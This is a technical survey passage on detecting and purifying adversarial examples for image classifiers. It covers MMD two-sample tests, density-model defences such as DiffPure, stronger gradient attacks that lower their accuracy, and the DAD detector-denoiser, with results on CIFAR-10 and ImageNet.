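At a 10% share, MMD on semantic features rejected near 5% of batches at every batch size, while MMD-DUAL's rejection rate rose from 19% to 58%. At a 1% share, no test rejected more than 9% of batches.

The power levels off partly because the reference set stays small. With n clean images and m queries, power depends on the sample sizes through a quantity of about nm/(n + m). When n = 100, this is 33 for 50 queries and 91 for 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. With 10,000 reference images, it would be 909 for 1,000 queries. A defender usually has that many clean images, so the table probably understates what large batches can achieve. But halving the adversarial share still quadruples the data needed.

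Single-image detectors also have trouble when so few images are adversarial. If 1% of 1,000 queries are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 clean images along with at most 10 adversarial ones.

### Harmless changes

New lighting, a different camera or a different mix of subjects can set off the test without any attack.

A simplified calculation suggests that a change in the mix of classes can raise MMD² more than an attack does. Suppose two images of the same class have an average similarity of s, and images of different classes have none. MMD² is then s times the sum of the squared differences in class frequencies. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so if one day's queries are half cats and half dogs, MMD² is 0.4s. A batch of adversarial images that resemble neither the clean images nor one another would give only 0.1s. The difference in V is also 0.4s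 for the cats and dogs and 0.1s for the adversarial images. VD would therefore not solve the problem, because it would flag the cats and dogs as less spread out than the reference images.

A defender who uses larger batches to catch diluted attacks will also flag more harmless changes. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that real data never match a reference distribution exactly, so a test of exact equality eventually rejects if the sample keeps growing.

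Zhou and colleagues tested one such change with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs whose makers imitated how the original test images were collected. With batches of 50 and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, PCD flagged 7.8% of clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%. Both detected every batch attacked with PGD at 4/255. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until each method flagged only 1% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD still detected 99.6% of the attacked batches and VD detected 99.9%.

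That is encouraging for small shifts. But CIFAR-10.1 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and was meant to resemble it, so it is a much milder change than new lighting or a new mix of subjects. The attacked batches also contained only adversarial images. A higher threshold would reduce the test's power more if only a fifth of the queries were adversarial.

### Tests that tolerate small differences

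Raising the threshold in this way amounts to testing a different hypothesis. A tolerant test rejects only if the distance between the two distributions exceeds a margin.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues build such a test from MMD in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025). They suggest setting the margin from a pair of datasets whose difference is acceptable, such as two photo collections on which the same classifier works well. If no such pair exists, one can add noise to the clean data and use the largest amount that still seems negligible.

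The permutation test does not work for this hypothesis, because the labels are no longer interchangeable when the distributions differ within the margin. Zhou, Peng and colleagues instead use the fact that the estimate approximately follows a bell curve when the true distance equals the margin. With m observations in each sample and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is

margin + 1.645 · σ/√m

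where σ is estimated from the data. They also rescale MMD², because pairs of distributions with the same MMD can be easier or harder to tell apart:

NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − E k(X, X′) − E k(Y, Y′))

The rescaled version of MMD is for kernels with a maximum of 1, and it gives a larger value when each distribution is tightly concentrated. In experiments on five datasets with a margin of 0.3, the rescaled test averaged 95.5% power, compared with 92.8% for plain MMD.

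The bell curve may be a poor approximation for small batches and small margins. Liu and Gandy found that equivalence tests built on the same approximation exceeded their nominal error rate in such cases. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the distributions differ by at least the margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the batch is close to clean data. Passing an ordinary two-sample test, by contrast, may only mean that the batch was too small to reveal a difference. A cautious defender might therefore prefer an equivalence test, but a small clean batch would often fail it too, because a few images are not enough to establish closeness.

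Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, worked out what tolerance costs. In one of their settings, a statistician observes 10,000 unknown numbers, each with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and tests whether their absolute values add up to more than a margin. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

| Margin | Excess over the margin that a test can detect |
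|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 |
| 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 |

A small margin makes testing no harder, but with a margin of 100, testing is as hard as estimating the total. Summing the squares of the observations and summing their absolute values work equally well when the margin is 0, but the sum of absolute values can tolerate a margin ten times as large before it loses power.

Kania and colleagues found that, for distances built on squares, tolerating differences up to about the smallest the test could detect anyway requires no extra data. MMD is a distance of this kind, so a tolerant MMD test should not need much more data than an ordinary one if the tolerated difference is small. With total variation, even a small tolerance can require more data. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) shows that, for distributions over a list of outcomes, the extra data needed depends on the tolerated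 difference divided by the square of the difference to detect. This ratio is the same for tolerating 0.01 while looking for 0.1 as for tolerating 0.25 while looking for 0.5.

None of these tests can separate an attack from a harmless change of the same size. If a new mix of subjects moves the statistic further than an attack does, any margin wide enough to allow the new mix also allows the attack. Nobody has published a tolerant version of USAD with a proven false-alarm rate, and Zhou and colleagues leave it for future work.

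### Queues, windows and waiting

To use a batch test on live traffic, an operator collects queries in a queue and tests them when the queue is full. A batch of 50 takes five seconds to fill at ten queries per second, but five minutes at ten per minute. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the batch size to the traffic. Smaller batches shorten the wait in quiet periods but lower the test's power.

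The operator can avoid the wait by answering queries immediately and testing them afterwards. An alarm then comes too late for the images in that batch, but the operator can still slow down the source and protect later queries. Waiting hardly matters for training or fine-tuning data, so the operator can test large batches before training starts.

A sliding window tests the most recent 50 queries each time a few new ones arrive. Suppose an attacker sends 25 adversarial images in a row. Separate batches of 50 may split them into groups of 12 and 13, about a quarter of each batch, but the sliding window will at some point contain all 25, which is half the window. In the experiments above, USAD detected 35% of batches that were 20% adversarial and 90% of those that were 40% adversarial, so a sliding window could make detection much more likely.

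But a sliding window also runs more tests, and the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each one. Even with separate batches of 50, a service with a million queries a day would run 20,000 tests and get about 1,000 false alarms. To get only one a day, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000 per test. A permutation test needs at least 19,999 shuffles to reach such a small p-value, and the stricter threshold would lower the test's power.

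False alarms may also come in runs. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over random choices of both the reference set and the batch. If an operator keeps using the same 100 reference images and that set happens to be unusual, every later batch would look slightly different from it. A larger reference set reduces this risk.

Computing time is a smaller problem. With 50 reference images and 50 queries, Zhou and colleagues measured the following times per test:

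| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| VD | 0.016 s | 0.015 s |
| MMD on semantic features | 0.024 s | 0.097 s |
| USAD | 0.132 s | 0.772 s |

USAD is slower because PCD needs 200 noisy copies of every image. Using 100 copies cut PCD's total running time by about 40% without reducing its power, but using 50 lowered its power from 50% to 35% in a test with ten queries. An operator could run VD on every window and USAD only when there is time, though this would miss attacks that only PCD detects.

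## Defences that model the density of clean data

A two-sample test needs a batch of queries, whereas a model of the density of clean data can assess each image as it arrives. Defenders have used such models to flag improbable inputs, to move inputs towards more probable images before classification, and to do the classification itself.

### Flagging, moving and classifying

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman and colleagues estimated a density over a classifier's late-layer values φ instead of over pixels. If the classifier assigns an input x to class t, its score is

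KDE(x) = average of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ²) over the clean training images xᵢ of class t

where σ is a bandwidth. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the detector flags an input if this score falls below a threshold. A low score means that the features are far from those of clean images with the same label.

Feinman and colleagues added a second measure for inputs near a decision boundary, based on how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. In some cases the combined detector ranked an adversarial image as more suspicious than a normal one at least 90% of the time. Carlini and Wagner defeated it and nine other detectors later that year.

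PixelDefend, from 2018, used an autoregressive model, which predicts the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. PixelDefend flagged improbable images and also searched for similar, more probable ones to classify instead. According to figures collected in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a CIFAR-10 classifier using PixelDefend correctly labelled 95% of clean images but only 9% of images from an attack designed for purifiers.

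Chen and colleagues turned a density model into a classifier in 2024. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule implies that the most likely label y for an image x is the one with the highest density p(x | y). A diffusion model, which is a neural network trained to remove noise from images, can approximate this comparison. The classifier adds noise to the image, runs the model once with each possible label to remove it, and picks the label with the smallest error. A noisy image of a cat should be easiest to restore when the model is given the label "cat". With 1,000 classes, though, this takes 1,000 runs for each noise level.

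### Diffusion purification step by step

Most current purifiers also use diffusion models. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known one, DiffPure, which begins by adding noise to the input:

x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is random Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t\* rises. With t\* = 0.1 and the usual noise schedule, DiffPure multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An attack limited to 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.06 on that scale.

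DiffPure then removes the noise in many small steps. Each step moves the image in the direction of the score, the gradient of the log density of noised images, and adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

The score tells the purifier how to denoise because of an identity called Tweedie's formula, which Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) use in *TARO*, a newer purifier:

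best guess at the clean value = y + σ² · (score at y)

Suppose clean values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Noised values then have variance 2, so the score at y = 2 is −2/2 = −1. The best guess of the clean value is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, which is halfway back to the mean because half of the variance is noise.

Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between noised clean images and noised adversarial images shrinks as the noise grows, but it need not become small. If the attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the noised versions of the clean and adversarial images are centred about ten standard deviations apart. Anyone who knew both originals could almost always tell which one the noise had been added to. DiffPure therefore relies on the denoiser removing the perturbation along with the noise.

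More noise hides the attack better but also destroys more of the information the classifier needs. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure against a stronger attack than the original evaluation used. Raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 increased accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 42% to 49% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 88%.

Nie and colleagues also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise level. The bound is therefore smallest with no purification. It explains why too much noise does harm, but it does not prove that purification brings an image closer to the original. In experiments, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification seldom restores the original response and mostly smooths the perturbation.

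### What a density model offers

A purifier returns a usable input instead of an alarm about a whole batch, and its developers need no adversarial examples for training.

Because training involves no particular attack, the defence may work against several kinds. Nie and colleagues tested three: a cap on the change to each pixel, a cap on the Euclidean length of the whole change, and small shifts in the positions of pixels. With DiffPure, the classifier got 70%, 71% and 55% of attacked images right. A network adversarially trained only on the first kind of attack got 49%, 19% and 5%. Later attacks have greatly lowered DiffPure's figure for the first kind, but adversarial training's poor transfer to other kinds of attack remains a weakness.

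The worst-case sample counts for smooth densities do not rule out such models either. Diffusion models produce convincing pictures after training on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images than those counts require. Like the successful MMD tests, these models evidently benefit from structure in photographs that the worst case leaves out.

DiffPure's main practical drawbacks are its running time, which grows with the number of denoising steps, and its sensitivity to colour. Nie and colleagues considered it too slow for real-time use.

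### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Flagging improbable inputs works only if the model assigns low densities to unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers.

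After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per pixel value and the CIFAR-10 images 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, this gap gives a typical house number a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole histogram of densities was shifted, so the gap did not come from a few unusual images. Two other types of model, including the type that PixelDefend uses, gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

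A Gaussian shows how this can happen without any error in the model. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when every value is 0, which would be a plain grey image. But random images from this distribution almost always lie about 55 units from that point. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for the house numbers, whose pixel values have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre.

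One response is a typicality test, which flags inputs with unusually high or unusually low density and would catch the grey image. House numbers are also not adversarial examples. The house-number result counts more against flagging than against purification, because a purifier only follows the score near its input and doesn't compare the densities of very different images.

### Densities depend on the coordinates

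Better training might have fixed Glow. Yet Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even the exact density does not settle which inputs are anomalous. The reason is the formula for changing coordinates. If z = f(x), where f is increasing, then

density of z = (density of x) / f′(x)

Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where f squeezes them together, it rises.

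Suppose each photograph in a collection has one brightness value x between 0 and 1, with density 2x, so bright photographs are more common. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and raising the stored value to the power 2.2 roughly recovers the amount of light. The table gives the exact density of a dark and a bright photograph in three coordinate systems.

| Coordinate | Dark photograph (x = 0.1) | Bright photograph (x = 0.9) |
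|---|---|---|
| Stored value, x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Square of the stored value, x² | 1 | 1 |
| Amount of light, x^2.2 | 1.44 | 0.93 |

Stored values, amounts of light and x² all carry the same information about a photograph. But a detector that flags the 5% of photographs with the lowest density would flag the darkest ones if it used stored values and the brightest ones if it used amounts of light. With x², every photograph has density 1, so the detector could not rank them, and the typicality test would fail too.

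Le Lan and Dinh also build an example with ordinary colour values. Nearly all pixels in their picture are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels cover a volume of colours 1,000 times as large as the white pixels do, so black and white have about the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey, while a person would pick out the white pixels.

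The attacker's budget applies to pixel values, which gives a defender a reason to measure density in them. But attacked images are not necessarily improbable, because a small change in pixel values can raise the density as easily as lower it.

Comparing distributions avoids part of this problem. Changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If attacked photographs had density 2 − 2x, a brightness of 0.1 would be nine times as probable among them as among clean ones in every row of the table. Total variation also stays the same. MMD does change, because its kernel measures distances in particular coordinates, which is why switching to semantic features improved the test so much. But distributions that are equal in one coordinate system are equal in all of them, and the permutation test controls false alarms in any coordinates.

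Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason, but a ratio requires a second distribution, so the defender has to guess what anomalies look like. Examples of an attack could supply that distribution, but the defender would then give up the advantage of training on clean data alone.

### Where the two approaches meet

Zhang and colleagues contrast their own defence with density-based ones, including DiffPure. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which learns the gradient of the log-density rather than a normalised density. A normalised density has to add up to 1 over all possible images, so a model of the form exp(−U(x))/Z must include the constant Z, which nobody can compute for photographs. The gradient of the log-density is −∇U(x), which does not contain Z. A network can learn this gradient by being trained to remove noise from images. The added noise also smooths the density, which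 should make it easier to learn.

The score still contains as much information as the density. Adding up slopes recovers the log-density except for a constant, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes the constant. A diffusion model therefore avoids the normalisation but must still describe clean images in detail. So the argument that a discrepancy is easier to learn because it is a single number still distinguishes the two approaches.

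The two approaches can also work together. Among the earlier statistical detectors that Zhang and colleagues cite is one that a different group published in 2023, based on the expected perturbation score. For each image x, the detector adds noise of many strengths and averages the scores that a pre-trained diffusion model computes:

EPS(x) = average over noise levels t of ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the noised image and pₜ is the density of noised clean images. The average is less erratic than a single score. The detector then computes the MMD between the query's EPS and those of a set of clean images, so it uses a density model to compute the features and MMD to compare them.

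This detector can judge a single query, and in that case the distinction between the approaches nearly disappears. If every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, as with a Gaussian kernel, MMD² for one query x becomes

1 + (average similarity among clean images) − 2 × (average similarity between x and the clean images)

Only the last term depends on x, so ranking queries by MMD is the same as ranking them by a kernel density estimate, as Feinman and colleagues' detector does. The two methods use different features, and Feinman and colleagues' detector makes a separate estimate for each class. MMD becomes a different kind of method only when there are several queries to compare with one another.

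Purifiers can also use the score to identify suspicious images and treat them differently. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level for each image according to the length of its score. Adjusting the noise level for each input may not help everywhere. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web shop pages and found that noise levels estimated from the input gave no more robustness than a fixed level.

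### How robust diffusion purification is now

In its original evaluation, DiffPure reached 70.6% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Its accuracy was much lower in later evaluations, mainly because they computed the attack's gradients correctly.

An attacker who knows the defence needs the gradient of the classifier's loss through every denoising step. Storing the intermediate results takes more memory than most graphics cards have, so Nie and colleagues used an approximation. A cruder shortcut, BPDA, computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. Mild filters such as JPEG compression do return their input nearly unchanged, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably.

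In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients by saving only the image after each step and recalculating the rest when needed. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. They averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications because DiffPure's noise differs each time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with DiffPure was 86% under BPDA and 43% under the attack using exact gradients. Accuracy with a purifier built on an energy-based model, an older kind of density model, fell from a published 55% to 6%.

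The randomness also makes defences harder to score. Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier after 10% of purifications. In a single trial, the attack usually fails, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raised this problem. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024, revised 2026) therefore counted a defence as successful only if every one of several purifications led to the right label. It also tested a majority vote among the purified copies, which is harder to attack.

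The table shows DiffPure's accuracy under attacks with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Kassis and colleagues used ten purified copies for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They also used a larger CIFAR-10 classifier than the others did.

| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, approximate gradients | 71% | 44% |
| Du and colleagues, average of 50 purifications | 43% | 34% |
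| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote | 39% | 30% |
| Kassis and colleagues, every copy must be right | 17% | 12% |

These tests used between 100 and 512 images each, so differences of a few points mean little. But even with the majority vote, DiffPure scores far below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

Kassis and colleagues blame the learned score for the success of attacks on purifiers. An ideal purifier would return images that are both probable under the clean density and close to the input, which should make most attacks fail. A real purifier estimates the score with a neural network, and an attacker can choose an input for which the estimate is wrong. The network is trained to remove random noise added to clean images, so there is little assurance that it will work on inputs that an attacker has pushed about ten standard deviations in one direction.

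Some of the robustness in the original evaluation may also have come from the randomness rather than the density. When Nie and colleagues used the same diffusion model without random noise in the denoising steps, accuracy under attack was only 40%. But the density does matter, since in Du and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack was 35% with a related purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 8% with one trained on a food dataset.

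Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, so that random noise is less likely to drown out the change. It limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes. Against DiffPure with majority voting, it left at most 3% of CIFAR-10 images and no ImageNet images correctly classified. Replacing the classifier with an adversarially trained one did not help, so vulnerability to this attack is not specific to density models.

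Newer purifiers have much higher reported accuracy. TARO repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target that combines denoised versions from several noise levels. Wesego and Rooshenas measured 88% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images when the attack approximated the gradient with a single step. When the attack followed the whole optimisation, accuracy on 128 images was 71%, close to that of the best adversarially trained network. Stronger attacks have sometimes overturned similar results. After correcting the gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another purifier, MimicDiffusion, from 93% to 26%, even with majority voting. A version of TARO with an added model of adversarial perturbations was 87.5% accurate under the stricter attack, but that model must be trained on adversarial examples, as DAD is.

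## Using the discrepancy to clean inputs as well as to detect them

An operator who discards every batch that fails a two-sample test also loses any clean images in those batches. This loss matters most when data are scarce, as with medical images of rare diseases. Zhang and colleagues designed DAD to keep every input and denoise the suspicious batches instead.

### A bound on the error rate

DAD's design starts from a theorem about a classifier's error rates. The clean risk is the probability that the classifier mislabels an image from the clean distribution C. The adversarial risk is the same probability for an image from the distribution A of attacked images. For a problem with two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that

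adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + L1(C, A)

where L1(C, A) is the L1 distance between the distributions, or twice their total variation distance (TV).

A short proof uses the set E of images that the classifier mislabels. The clean risk is the probability of E under C, and the adversarial risk is its probability under A. By definition, TV is at least as large as the difference between the two:

adversarial risk − clean risk = A(E) − C(E) ≤ TV(C, A) = L1(C, A)/2

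This argument works for any number of classes, and the term it adds to the clean risk is half as large as in the published theorem.

The theorem assumes that an attack never changes an image's true label, so that E is the same set for both distributions. Zhang and colleagues regard this as almost true by definition, since the budget is meant to keep the label the same. The assumption has to be limited to perturbations of clean images, because it cannot hold for every possible image. With a budget of 8/255, 32 steps can turn any image into any other, so if no step changed the label, all images would have the same label. For clean photographs and this budget, the assumption seems reasonable.

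Similar bounds exist for domain adaptation, where developers train a model on one kind of data and use it on another. Those bounds contain an extra constant to allow for the same input having different labels in the two settings. The new bound has no such constant because of the assumption about labels. A talk by DAD's lead author, *How to Improve Model Robustness?* (Zhang, 2025), describes the bound as tight because it lacks the constant, but that absence doesn't come from a sharper proof.

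### A large distance that is hard to observe

Suppose an attack raises a classifier's error rate from 5% to 95%. The set E then has probability 0.05 under the clean distribution and 0.95 under the attacked one, so TV must be at least 0.90 and the L1 distance at least 1.80. Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from clean data, and these bounds give the minimum size of that difference in this case.

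With labelled queries, a defender could detect this difference from three images. The classifier would misclassify at least two of them 0.7% of the time if they were clean, and 99.3% of the time if they were attacked. But without the true labels, a defender can't tell when the classifier is wrong. With two classes, a defender who could tell would need no other defence, because they could reverse each wrong answer.

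A test without labels has to rely on other differences between the distributions, and the theorem doesn't show how easy those are to find. For smooth densities over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst-case formula for testing still gives about 10^35 samples at a TV of 0.90, ignoring constants.

A large distance also doesn't imply a high error rate. Suppose a camera's software starts rounding one corner pixel to an even brightness value. About half of the old photographs have an odd value there and none of the new ones do, so the TV distance is at least 0.5. The bound would allow the error rate to rise by 50 percentage points, but rounding one corner pixel would hardly affect the classifier.

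### From the bound to a training objective

The theorem suggests using a denoiser as a defence. If the denoiser moves attacked images closer to the clean distribution, it reduces TV and so lowers the highest error rate that the bound allows.

For this to work, the denoiser must preserve the true labels as well. A denoiser could turn every attacked cat into a typical clean dog and every attacked dog into a typical clean cat. If cats and dogs were equally common, the denoised images would follow the clean distribution exactly and TV would be 0, but the classifier would get nearly every label wrong. DAD therefore also trains its denoiser to make the classifier's answers correct, which requires labelled images.

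Zhang and colleagues also minimise an estimate of MMD² rather than the L1 distance. With a kernel that never exceeds 1, the MMD is at most the L1 distance, so a small L1 distance implies a small MMD. The theory would require the converse, that a small MMD implies a small L1 distance, but this can fail. For example, if every clean value is 0 and every attacked value is 0.01, the distributions do not overlap, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 is only about 0.01.

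A trained kernel responds much more strongly to the differences that attacks leave. But Zhang and colleagues train the kernel on attacked images and then keep it fixed while the denoiser learns. The denoiser's outputs follow a new distribution, which may differ from clean data in ways this kernel hardly measures. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

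### Training and running DAD

DAD protects a classifier that developers have already trained on clean images, and it leaves that classifier unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues first learn the kernel. They attack the training images with the minimum-margin attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack, using a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They then take the kernel that Gao and colleagues introduced, which works on semantic features, and tune it on clean and attacked images to maximise the power criterion, MMD²/σ.

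The second step is to train the denoiser, an image-to-image network called DUNET. Each attacked image first receives random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about eight times the attack's budget on CIFAR-10. The denoiser then processes the noisy images, and training adjusts it to minimise

MMD²(clean batch, denoised batch) + 0.01 × classification loss

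The classification loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of a denoised image.

The labels still matter at a weight of 0.01. A classifier that gave each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability would have a cross-entropy of 6.9, which would add 0.069 to the total. By comparison, DAD treats a batch of ImageNet images as attacked when MMD² reaches 0.02. Once the denoiser has reduced the MMD, the labels may provide most of the remaining training signal.

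At test time, DAD collects queries into batches of 100 and computes MMD² between each batch and clean images that neither training step used. If MMD² is below a threshold, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, every image in the batch goes through the denoiser first. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to choose thresholds of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet.

A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would with a detector that discards batches. On CIFAR-10, sending clean images through the denoiser lowers accuracy from 94% to 85%. Zhang and colleagues aim for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and at that rate overall accuracy on clean images would fall by about half a percentage point.

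### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compared DAD with adversarially trained networks and with purifiers, the strongest of which was Lee and Kim's diffusion-based method, published in 2023. The table gives the percentage of images that each defence classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 tests used a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and an attack budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255.

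| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 87.51 | 63.38 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | 71.48 | 38.71 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.74 | 42.15 |
| DAD | 94.16 | 67.53 | 78.61 | 53.85 |

The abstract of the published version makes the same general claim, that DAD improves both clean and robust accuracy on the two datasets.

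Zhang and colleagues attacked DAD and the purifiers with PGD, using 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. They averaged each gradient over 20 random draws because these defences use random noise. Their attack on DAD also accounted for its detector and denoiser. They used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, because those had been trained against PGD and would have scored too well against it. DAD got 72.21% right against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which is higher than the PGD result in the table.

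DAD's lead over adversarial training is small on a larger network, WideResNet-70-16. DAD got 67.68% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right, with a standard deviation of 0.87, and the best adversarially trained network got 66.56%. The leading entry on RobustBench scored higher than both, at 73.71%, but used much more training data.

DAD's lead over purifiers also depends on the kind of attack. When Zhang and colleagues capped the Euclidean length of the perturbation at 0.5 instead of capping the change to each pixel value, DAD got 84.38% right and Lee and Kim's purifier 83.59%, a difference within one standard deviation of DAD's results. DAD's denoiser had trained only on attacks with a per-pixel cap, so its large lead against those attacks may come partly from that training. The Euclidean attack was also weaker, which left less room for any defence to outperform the others.

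DAD did not need to train on exactly the same attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked four other networks and gave the resulting images to DAD. It classified 80% to 81% of them correctly at a budget of 8/255, and almost as many at 12/255, which was larger than any budget it had trained on. But an attacker who has to craft images on a different network is much weaker than one who knows the classifier and the defence.

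DAD's accuracy also varied a lot with how the attacker computed gradients. Zhang and colleagues measured 87.13% for DAD and 88.40% for Lee and Kim's purifier under BPDA, a shortcut that ignores what a purifier does to its input. DAD's accuracy was almost 20 percentage points lower under the stronger PGD attack.

### What the detector and the denoiser contribute

Zhang and colleagues also tested DAD without its detector, so that every batch went through the denoiser. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

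| Version | Clean | Attacked, 8/255 per value | Attacked, Euclidean length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser only | 85.07 | 71.76 | 85.01 |
| Denoiser and detector | 94.16 | 67.53 | 84.37 |

The detector raises clean accuracy by 9 percentage points but lowers accuracy under the first attack by 4. The robustness must therefore come from the denoiser, which on its own beats Lee and Kim's purifier by 16 points under that attack. The detector keeps clean batches away from the denoiser, which would damage them. It probably reduces robustness somewhat because it mistakes some attacked batches for clean ones.

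Adding random noise before the denoiser helps a little. Without the noise, accuracy under attack was about 2 points lower, at 65.31%, when the attack's change to each pixel value was capped, and about 3 points lower, at 81.04%, when the Euclidean size of the whole change was capped.

Zhang and colleagues also combined DAD with four adversarially trained classifiers. In batches containing only attacked images, this raised accuracy from 44–49% to 48–52% at the largest batch size they tried. When only 10% of the images were adversarial, the gains were below one percentage point, and one classifier did slightly worse. Replacing the ordinary classifier with these therefore did not appear to make DAD more robust, since it had reached 67.53% with the ordinary one.

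### How much depends on the threshold

The threshold mattered a great deal on ImageNet but hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 for attacks that cap the change to each pixel value. Against these attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was the same at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.70 and fell by about 2 points at 1.00.

| Threshold for MMD² | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 and 0.015 | 76.61 | 53.75 |
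| 0.020 and 0.025 | 78.61 | 53.75 |
| 0.030 to 0.050 | 78.61 | 0.46 |

At a threshold of 0.030, nearly all the attacked batches passed as clean and went to a classifier with no protection. Only a narrow range of thresholds therefore gave the best results on both measures, and the chosen value of 0.02 is at the lower end of that range.

Batches of slightly different images could easily fall outside this range. A harmless change in the data would raise MMD² and send clean batches to the denoiser, which would reduce accuracy somewhat. A weaker attack would lower MMD², and DAD might then apply no defence. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two distributions become the same as the budget approaches 0, which is why ImageNet, with its smaller budget, needed a lower threshold than CIFAR-10. In practice, though, the defender has to choose one threshold without knowing the budget.

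### Batches that contain both kinds of image

The next table gives the accuracy over all images in a CIFAR-10 batch, clean and attacked together. The other defences treat each image separately, so their figures are weighted averages of their clean and attacked accuracy.

| Adversarial share | DAD | Lee and Kim's purifier | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.22 | 86.73 | 85.10 |
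| 20% | 87.15 | 83.29 | 82.68 |
| 30% | 81.77 | 79.86 | 80.27 |
| 50% | 77.78 | 72.99 | 75.45 |
| 70% | 74.22 | 66.12 | 70.62 |
| 100% | 67.53 | 55.82 | 63.38 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the shape of DAD's results to its detector, which often classifies a batch as clean when few of its images are adversarial. Once about 30% or more of the images are adversarial, the batch goes to the denoiser, and accuracy falls more slowly as the share rises.

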